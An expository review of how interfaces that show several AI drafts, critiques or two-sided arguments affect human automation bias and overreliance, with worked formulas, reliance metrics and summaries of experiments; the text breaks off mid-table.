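# Interfaces that show competing AI drafts and critiques: effects on human judgement and overreliance

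## What these interfaces show, and why people accept wrong AI answers

Most AI assistants reply to a question with one answer. Some interfaces instead show several candidate answers side by side, a written critique next to an answer, or arguments for opposite conclusions. A related group of designs withholds the AI's answer until users have committed to their own judgement. Companies build these interfaces for various reasons, such as giving writers a choice of wording, but most of the research concerns error. AI models sometimes give wrong answers in polished prose, and users often accept them. A second draft or a critique might make users check the AI's answer more carefully. Experiments test whether it does, building on decades of research into how people defer to cockpit automation and diagnostic software.

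### One question, five displays

The screens in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) are real examples of the first two displays. The study gave a small logic puzzle to GPT-4, a large language model (a program that generates text word by word) from 2023. In the puzzle, three unrelated women, Keira, Clarissa and Olive, each have a sibling. Olive has a sister, and the other two have brothers. Keira is the eldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Which one has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, because she has a brother and is the youngest in her family.

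When the interface shows a single answer, the user reads a short paragraph that wrongly names Keira. The paragraph states that the youngest children's brothers must be older, which should have led to the right woman. The user can reread the reasoning or solve the puzzle from scratch, but has nothing to compare the answer with.

An interface can show several drafts, or complete candidate answers, from the same model. Of the ten drafts that Swoopes and colleagues displayed together, eight began by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, though a couple of the eight switched partway and argued for Clarissa. Showing the drafts together lets the user see how much the model's answers vary. A language model draws its words from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce different answers, and a user who sees only one cannot tell how different the others would have been.

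Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini, was an early public example. When it launched in March 2023, Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, told users that they would often get "a few different drafts" and could pick the best starting point. This was more a convenience for writers than a safeguard, although they also acknowledged that models like Bard can present false information confidently, and included a screenshot in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. A "view other drafts" button opened three responses to the same prompt. 9to5Google (2023) noted that the alternatives often held little extra information, with recipes the most common exception, and that Google was about to release an update to make them more varied. A how-to guide from 9to5Google described the three drafts as the same answer presented slightly differently, so comparing them would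 have given users little help in catching errors.

An interface can also show drafts from several models. The user might see "Keira" from GPT-4 beside "Clarissa" from another company's system, much as in Microsoft's Council feature. Disagreement then reflects differences in training as well as random variation in sampling. Agreement may also be stronger evidence that an answer is correct, but only to the extent that the models don't make the same mistakes.

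A two-sided explanation presents the case for Keira alongside the case for Clarissa. In a variant called debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. Two-sided explanations give the user reasons against each answer, which a set of drafts may not include, but they also give the user a well-written case for the wrong answer.

Finally, the screen can show a draft with a critique. The draft still names Keira, but beside it is a note that Keira is the eldest, so her brother must be younger. (Microsoft's Critique feature has one model review another's draft.) A good critique leaves the user one line to check instead of a whole paragraph. If the critique is bad, the user looks for a fault that does not exist, or checks less carefully because the critique missed the real one.

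### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output and give too little weight to information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes an early definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly because the software raised no alert. It also leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert.

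Errors of commission and omission also occur with generated text. Lawyers made an error of commission when they filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist, all from a language model (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). A reader makes an error of omission if a chatbot's summary of a medicine leaves out a side effect and the reader never thinks to ask about it. A second draft might help simply by including what the first left out.

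Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust an assistant and still paste in its answer to meet a deadline. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting output that is right. Any display that makes users more suspicious may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so researchers have formulas that score the two separately.

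Two systematic reviews contain much of what was known about this before the present generation of AI. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers and included 74. Workload, task complexity, time pressure, and users' experience, trust and confidence all affected the bias. They listed possible remedies, including training, emphasising users' accountability, and screen design choices about where the advice appears, whether it comes with an updated confidence level, and whether the system offers information instead of a recommendation. Displaying arguments on both sides comes close to that last idea.

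The second review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found automation bias in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where verifying the machine's output was complicated. Human-factors researchers had mostly held that the bias arose only when people did several tasks at once. Only 40 of 890 papers met the review's criteria, 6 of them from health care, and few reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition, so the finding is suggestive at best. It does fit chatbots, because asking a question and reading the reply is a single task, and verifying the reply is often much harder than asking.

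### Why a fluent answer goes unchecked

Before accepting an answer, a user needs to judge how likely it is to be wrong, but the text gives little evidence of this. The model may have been close to producing a different answer, and the user sees only one. Swoopes and colleagues argue that a single, definitive-looking response leads people to assume that the model has one correct answer and is sure of it. The model's wording rarely corrects this impression because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, current models cannot reliably express uncertainty.

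So the user judges the answer by its style instead. Orderly structure, citations and an assured tone are fair evidence of a human writer's expertise, since people who do not know a subject usually have trouble writing well about it. A language model produces all of them whether or not the content is right, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users come to mistake polish for reliability. How much this adds to automation bias is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the worry plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

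Checking an answer takes effort. The user has to open a source or redo a calculation, and has other things to do. Most answers are right, so most checks turn up nothing, and the user learns that checking is a waste of time. As failures get rarer, people get worse at catching them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment on prescribing software, notes that more accurate automation is known to raise the rate of automation bias.

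A simple rule puts these pieces together. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the effort of checking, all in comparable units. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant for a figure to put in a report. The figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, correcting an error later would take 60 minutes, and checking the figure now takes 4 minutes. Without a check, corrections take 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so the worker should check. But the worker has to guess the chance of error. If smooth prose lowers that guess to 2%, the expected correction time seems to be only 1.2 minutes, so the worker skips the check. Assuming a check always finds the error, skipping it takes 2 minutes more per answer, on average, than always checking.

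Each display is an attempt to shift one side of that inequality.

| Display | Term it targets | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | None | The user guesses *p* from style and past experience |
| Several drafts from one model | The user's estimate of *p* | Disagreement raises it; agreement lowers it |
| Drafts from several models | The user's estimate of *p* | The same, with less risk that every draft contains one shared error |
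| Arguments on both sides | The user's estimate of *p*, and *c* | The user meets reasons for doubt without having to search for them |
| Draft with a critique | Mainly *c* | The user knows which line to check |

None of them alters *L*, which depends on what the user does with the answer. Accountability, which Goddard and colleagues list as a remedy, would raise it. Designs that require the user's own judgement first work differently, because they don't let the user skip the effort.

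In the office example, seeing two drafts with different figures might raise the worker's guess at the chance of error to 50%. The expected loss would then be 30 minutes, which easily justifies a 4-minute check. A critique that points to the doubtful figure and a place to look it up might cut the check to 1 minute, which would be worthwhile even at the mistaken guess of 2%. However, the worker has to read the extra text whether or not the answer is wrong. If a perfect display raised doubts about exactly the wrong answers, the worker would spend 4 minutes checking one answer in ten, an average of 0.4 minutes per answer, compared with 4 minutes when checking everything. Even this display would save time only if reading it took less than 3.6 minutes per answer.

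The rule also implies that overreliance is sometimes reasonable. If looking up the figure took 10 minutes, the worker would do better to accept it, even though one in ten accepted figures would be wrong. An experimenter would still count accepting those wrong figures as overreliance.

The effort of checking is an incomplete psychological explanation for why people accept wrong AI answers. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which some people made the error even though they had already opened enough information to establish that the software was wrong.

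### The bias with current AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. In one experiment the report cites, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

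Experts also accept wrong AI answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. They first did this without AI, then at least two weeks later judged the same images with an AI's prediction, its cell detections and some explanatory examples on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a small model for detecting cells rather than a language model, and it was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially off on the rest.

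On average, the AI's help made the experts more accurate. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires, and scored an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided judgements, an expert moved to the AI's side of the cut-off. Although average error fell, more of these changes went from right to wrong (38) than from wrong to right (29). The 38 harmful changes put automation bias at about 7% of judgements.

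The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and no such error could occur, so the rate among the cases at risk must be higher. But some of the 38 may be random variation, since experts sometimes give different estimates when they judge the same image twice, and no comparison group did so without AI.

There were 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without, but those made with it were larger, with an average miss of 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have been shown. In their statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's earlier judgement had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The AI's prediction still influenced experts when it was worse than their own, though less strongly. The experts' confidence also rose, from 3.30 to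 3.64 on a five-point scale.

The effect looks far bigger in an experiment that isolates wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and it would be unusual in a clinic for a system to start flawlessly and then make so many errors.

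There is less evidence on chatbots, but it supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they went from a right answer to a wrong one. The gain in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found automation bias in physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they used an advanced language model.

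Users might learn *p* by watching an AI fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where success earned them 50 cents. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what using the tool was worth to them. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

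People lowered their bids in response to errors, but not by much. A bidder who assumed the tool would perform as demonstrated and cared only about average winnings would have offered 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents, whereas the real bids fell by 6. The comparison is rough, since participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill at it. Still, they undervalued the tool most when it performed best. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because a tool that fails at simple things is hard to predict, but the difference (23 cents against 25) was not statistically significant. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, not acceptance of its wrong answers, so the experiment concerns the user's estimate of *p* and doesn't show what people do with an answer once they have it.

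### What more text might do

Most of these designs rest on the hope that disagreement between drafts will give users evidence about a particular answer while they are deciding whether to accept it. Users can infer little about that answer from the tool's past error rate. If two drafts give different figures, at least one is wrong, and the user knows where to start checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* lends this hope some support, citing Heudel and colleagues' observation that automation bias is especially marked where an interface encourages acceptance by default. Designers can change that default, even though time pressure and hard cases are part of the job.

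Users may not interpret the display as its designers intend. In the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues, one of the 19 participants said that disagreement among ten answers would lower their trust, which is the desired reaction, but also took the variety of facts as a sign that the model was knowledgeable. Another participant took the overlap between the ten answers as a sign of reliability.

Ten answers are also a lot to read. Lyell and Coiera associate automation bias with mental load and suggest reducing that load, but all of these displays add to it. A model can also write a convincing argument or critique in support of a false conclusion, and someone who could not judge the original answer may be no better able to judge two essays about it.

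Agreement between drafts can mislead users most of all, because drafts from one model share the same training and can repeat the same mistake. In the puzzle about the three women, eight of GPT-4's ten answers opened by choosing Keira. A user who counted those opening lines would choose her too, and might well feel more confident than a user who had seen only one answer.

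## How reliance and epistemic humility are measured

Most experiments on appropriate reliance ask people for an answer twice, once before they see the AI's answer and once after. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI changed someone's mind. For example, a person who names Keira after reading GPT-4's answer to the sibling puzzle may have already picked Keira before reading it.

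### Before and after advice

Psychologists devised the judge-advisor design to study how people take advice from one another. A person, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and then gives a final one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied it to hotel reviews, some genuine and some invented by crowd-workers. The advisor was a small text classifier. Each of the 16 trials had three steps:

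1. The participant read a review, judged it genuine or fake, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.
2. The AI's verdict appeared. For half of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced it.
3. The participant kept or changed the answer and rated their confidence again.

The researchers then compared both answers with the truth. For their reliance scores they set aside trials where the participant's first answer matched the AI's, since nobody can tell whether a person who already agrees is relying on the AI. The usual measures are:

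- Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements
- RAIR (relative AI reliance) = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right
- RSR (relative self-reliance) = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong
- Overreliance = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers shown
- Underreliance = right AI answers rejected ÷ right AI answers shown

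When the user and the AI disagree on a two-option question, overreliance is 1 − relative self-reliance (RSR), and underreliance is 1 − relative AI reliance (RAIR). Researchers differ on how to count cases where the user and the AI agree. If both start out wrong and the user keeps the wrong answer, an older convention counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten followed each convention, so two papers' figures for "overreliance" may not be comparable.

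Measured overreliance also depends on which trials are in the denominator. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. But the AI was right in many of those trials. Among only the trials with wrong AI advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

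For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5.

These measures suit chatbots poorly, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A user can accept one claim in a reply and reject the next, or agree with the argument and ignore the recommendation. Showing several drafts makes reliance even harder to measure, because there may be no single AI answer to accept. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) score people against the majority of the AIs, which works for yes-or-no questions but not for essays.

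### Fewer accepted errors, same accuracy

Take 100 two-option cases in which the user and the AI first disagree. The AI is right in 60 of them and the user in 40. Some users see one AI answer. Others see two drafts, of which the first counts as the AI's answer. With one answer, RAIR is 0.8 and RSR is 0.3. With two drafts, both are 0.6. (The figures are hypothetical.)

| Outcome | One answer | Two drafts |
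|---|---|---|
| User switches to the AI's right answer | 48 | 36 |
| User keeps a wrong answer against right advice | 12 | 24 |
| User keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 12 | 24 |
| User switches to the AI's wrong answer | 28 | 16 |
| Final answers right | 60 | 60 |

The second draft cuts accepted errors from 28 to 16, but users also reject twice as much good advice. Their accuracy stays at 60%, the same as if they had accepted every AI answer. A researcher who measured only overreliance would still see an improvement.

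It is tempting to conclude that the second draft merely made people more suspicious. That's not quite right, and signal detection theory explains why. The theory separates how well people tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily they say yes (response bias). Here, "yes" means switching to the AI's answer. A switch to right advice is a hit and a switch to wrong advice is a false alarm, so the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. The standard formulas are:

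Sensitivity: *d′* = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

Response bias: *c* = −½ × [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A *d′* of zero means users switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. A negative *c* means they lean towards switching.

With one answer, *d′* is 0.32 and *c* is −0.68. With two drafts, *d′* is 0.51 and *c* is 0. Users have become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but much less willing to take advice of either kind. If willingness alone had changed, RAIR and RSR would both be about 0.56, and 56 final answers would be right. If discernment alone had improved, about 63 would be right. In this example, the gain from better discernment happens to cancel the loss from greater doubt. Greater doubt lowers accuracy because the AI is right in most of the disagreements, so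 it makes sense to favour its advice.

The same arithmetic makes the hotel-review results look weaker. Without highlighted words, RSR was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched in 30% of the cases where the AI was right and 28% of those where it was wrong, so they were reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was good. With the highlights, the rates were 39% and 31%, which suggests more discernment, although the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

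Explanations can also shift bias the other way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples took good advice more often than with explanations that listed influential features (a higher RAIR), but resisted bad advice less often than with no explanation (a lower RSR).

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people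 tell right advice from wrong.

### Putting a number on humility

Epistemic humility means holding beliefs with no more confidence than the evidence supports and being ready to revise them. Experiments measure it through people's calibration, willingness to revise their beliefs, and recognition of what they cannot judge.

Calibration is the easiest to score. Of the answers a well-calibrated person gives with 70% confidence, about 70% turn out right. The Brier score takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. For someone who is 90% confident:

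Right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

Wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The Brier score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. Always stating 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25. In the worked example, users got 60% of final answers right with either display. If they felt 90% sure after seeing one answer, their score would be 0.33. If seeing two drafts lowered their confidence to 60%, it would be 0.24. So a display could make people better calibrated without making them more accurate, and an experiment that recorded only accuracy would not detect the improvement.

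The Brier score reflects both calibration and how much surer people are when they are right than when they are wrong. It requires probabilities, but many experiments instead collect confidence ratings on a five- or seven-point scale. In the tumour-cell experiment, such ratings showed that the pathologists felt surer with the AI's help, but not whether they were too sure.

RAIR roughly measures willingness to revise, but only if RSR is reported with it. A person who switches to the AI's answer every time has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, which I'd call deference rather than humility.

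It is harder to test whether people recognize what they cannot judge. An experimenter could offer an "I can't tell" button and see whether people press it on the questions they would otherwise get wrong. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, the image hid one of the three identifying features, so nobody could confirm the answer by eye. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left those rounds out when counting automation bias. The same rounds would be the most interesting for a test of humility, because people should have low confidence in their answers whatever the AI recommends.

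Trusting the AI less is not the same as epistemic humility, because it can make users more confident in their own answers. Suppose a user disagrees with the AI on a two-option question and thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right. Exactly one of them is right, so the user must give their own answer a 30% chance. If a conflicting second draft then lowers the user's figure for the AI to 40%, their confidence in their own answer must rise to 60%, even though they have learned nothing new about the question. That might be reasonable if their unaided answers to such questions are right about 60% of the time. If those answers are usually wrong, the second draft has made the user overconfident.

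Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who rejects good advice may distrust the AI or may simply feel sure of their first answer. Researchers can't tell which from behaviour alone. It would help to ask participants how confident they are before they see the advice, and to compare that confidence with the accuracy of their first answers.

### Choices that sway the result

Experimenters decide how often the AI is wrong, and that can decide which display wins. Keep the RAIR and RSR from the worked example, and change only the number of disagreements in which the AI is right:

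| AI right, out of 100 disagreements | Final answers right with one answer | Final answers right with two drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 70 | 60 |

Real users might adapt to a better or worse AI, so the table exaggerates. But researchers need plenty of errors to study overreliance, and often include more than the AI would normally make. The hotel-review classifier was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it would be right on half. Participants could ignore such an AI without losing accuracy. Those without highlights were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after. A high error rate makes any interface that raises doubts look better, and the same interface could do harm when the AI is nearly always right.

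People's questionnaire answers about trust are also a weak guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. The public took part three years earlier, in 2022, but trust also didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice in the combined data. A display that lowers trust ratings may therefore have no effect on overreliance.

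### Better than what?

Experimenters can compare people using an interface with people working alone, with the AI working alone, or with people who see a single AI answer, and the result may depend on which comparison they choose. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

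In one of those experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The combination did much better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Consistent with this, combinations in the wider data beat the better party by 0.46 where people were stronger, and fell short of it by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2023, so cases where the AI is stronger are probably much more common now.

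If people using a two-draft interface reached 71% accuracy on the hotel reviews, it would beat the single-answer interface at 69%, and a designer choosing between the two should adopt it. They would still be less accurate than the AI alone, but that matters only if the decision can be left to the AI, and for legal, ethical or safety reasons it often can't.

The losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 results the true effect could easily be zero. Explanations and confidence statements from the AI made no significant difference on average.

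Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the picture is too bleak. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the right answers during the task. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 questions with no practice or feedback, so people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues' argument that some experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the right answer. Even an ideally rational person would fail in those experiments, so it seems unfair to call that failure a bias.

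When participants got both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (0.30, with an interval that includes zero). When participants got explanations but no feedback, the pair clearly did worse than the better one alone (−0.31). Studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, and none of the 74 varied feedback within the experiment.

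## Several answers from one model

The simplest way to test an AI's answer is to ask the same model the same question again. The second answer may differ from the first, depending on how the software picks each word and how strongly the model favours one answer.

### Why the drafts differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Early picks matter a lot because every later token depends on the text so far. In the sibling puzzle, a draft that opens with "Keira" usually goes on to argue for Keira.

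A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (the sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all possible tokens)

Suppose GPT-4 starts its answer to the puzzle with Keira 80% of the time and Clarissa 20%, roughly as its ten drafts suggest. Swoopes and colleagues ran it at temperature 1 to get noticeable variation within ten answers. At that temperature, two drafts would start with different names 32% of the time. At 0.5, Keira's share rises to 94%, and two drafts would differ only 11% of the time. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so every draft starts with Keira, the wrong answer. A designer can therefore make drafts agree more often by lowering the temperature, without making them more accurate.

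### What a second draft can catch

Take a question with one right answer and one possible wrong answer, and let *r* be the chance that any single draft is right. The model writes each draft without access to the other, so the chances multiply:

Both right: *r*²

Drafts disagree: 2*r*(1 − *r*)

Both wrong: (1 − *r*)²

| Chance that a draft is right | Both right | Drafts disagree | Both wrong | Right answers among agreeing pairs |
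|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 69% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 0.3% |

When each of two drafts has a 60% chance of being right, they disagree in nearly half of all cases. Disagreement warns the user of an error but doesn't show which draft is wrong, since the first is right in exactly half of the disagreements. Agreement should raise the user's confidence only from 60% to 69%. When each draft has a 5% chance of being right, the two agree about nine times in ten, almost always on the wrong answer. A user who takes agreement as confirmation would be better off seeing only one draft.

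With only two possible answers, the second draft contradicts a wrong first draft only if the second is right. The share of wrong first drafts it catches therefore equals its chance of being right, which is 60% in one case and 5% in the other, so the method works worst on the questions the model most often gets wrong. Adding more drafts has limited benefit. With ten drafts at 5% each, there is a 40% chance that at least one is right, but it would usually be outnumbered nine to one.

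Many questions have more than one possible wrong answer, which makes errors easier to spot by comparing drafts. A model that makes up a date may make up a different one each time, in which case two drafts conflict even though both are wrong.

The chance *r* depends on the question as much as on the model. Two models can each get 60% of a set of questions right but differ in how often their drafts disagree. If one has a 60% chance of being right on every question, two of its drafts disagree 48% of the time. If the other is always right on six questions in ten and always wrong on the rest, its drafts never disagree. A designer can't tell from a published accuracy figure which kind of model they have.

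Some of a model's errors change when it is asked the same question again, and others repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions from nine models of different sizes in the Qwen and Llama families. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain. The models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards, and a higher temperature would presumably have reduced the agreement between answers.

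Tan and colleagues also tried an automatic version of the two-draft check, which draws several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. On science questions answered by a small Llama model, the check scored 88% for unstable errors but only 46% for self-consistent ones, which resampling hides because the model repeats them. A different model may not share these errors. Of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led a larger Llama model to make the same errors consistently.

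### How people read conflicting drafts

Before running their main experiment, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, looked at how ChatGPT's answers vary in practice. In September 2023 they put 20 questions to it, then repeated each question, reworded it, or asked whether the first answer was correct. The 60 resulting pairs of answers differed in five ways:

- The main answers differed, and so did the supporting details.
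- One answer gave more details than the other.
- The answers gave different details in support of the same conclusion.
- One answer expanded on details that both contained.
- The answers had the same content in different words.

The last kind was the most common, so most of the differences a user sees between drafts may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The experiment used one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? The correct answer was the United Kingdom, and the wrong passages named Germany. The researchers edited the passages to match in length and detail, then showed each of 252 people one, two or three of them. Participants could not search the web. They gave their own answer first, and afterwards answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

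People who read conflicting passages rated the AI 0.16 standard deviations lower. They also scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on comprehension after Lee and colleagues adjusted for how many of the passages were right and which came first. Without that adjustment, average scores were about the same. The gain was clear with two passages (0.11 standard deviations) but not significant with three. One reader of two conflicting passages said they "made me think more about what the text was saying". Some readers of three passages counted how many supported each answer, and one felt confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three named it.

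The experiment mainly measured comprehension, not reliance. Even the comprehension score doesn't measure comprehension alone, because one of the three questions asked for the country, and a reader who perfectly understood a passage about Germany got it wrong. The experiment does provide a small count of people who changed their answers. When every passage on the screen gave the same answer, 36 of the 38 people whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one, and 18 of the 19 whose first answer was right switched to the wrong one. When three passages split two to one, 27 of 38 people switched to the majority answer when it was right, and 11 of 16 did when it was wrong.

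On the measures used for hotel reviews, RAIR (the rate of switching to correct advice) fell from 95% to 71%, and the rate of switching to wrong advice fell from 95% to 69%. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when to follow it. These percentages are based on very few cases, and they exclude the most promising display, which showed two conflicting passages and so had no majority to follow.

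Lee and colleagues recommend showing two drafts for weaker models and a single answer when accuracy exceeds about 90%. This is hard to reconcile with their own simulation, in which the comprehension gain from two passages grew as the AI became more accurate. At high accuracy, both passages in most pairs are correct, so the gain can't come from noticing a conflict. Perhaps people remember more when they read the same facts twice.

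Swoopes and colleagues showed participants up to ten answers at once, instead of two or three. Each of the 19 participants considered one question three times: with a single GPT-4 answer, with ten, and with ten plus coloured highlighting. The questions were the sibling puzzle, who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and how to keep a healthy work-life balance. The display had no statistically significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, mental workload or how human the AI seemed.

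With so few participants, mostly graduate students, the study can't rule out a real effect. The design may also have hidden one, because everyone kept the same question throughout and half of them saw the ten-answer displays first. Those participants already knew how much the answers varied when they rated the single one.

The interviews are more informative. After reading the ten answers to the sibling puzzle, one participant concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", the reaction a designer would want. On Jupiter and Saturn, where the drafts agreed, another participant said "I wouldn't even check Google" if the main answer never changed. Those answers were right, but the same habit would let through any error the model repeated in every draft. One participant took variety as a sign of knowledge, and another, who read the work-life advice, trusted ten answers more because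 there was always something in them to approve of. A user who picks the draft that matches a prior opinion becomes more confident without any new evidence.

### Contradictions and repeats in ordinary use

Chatbot users can already produce a second draft by asking again. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then had them answer the questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

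A larger experiment with 308 people tested single responses from an invented AI called Theta. Each person answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, and Theta was wrong on half. Responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

| Response | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Final answers right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
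| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
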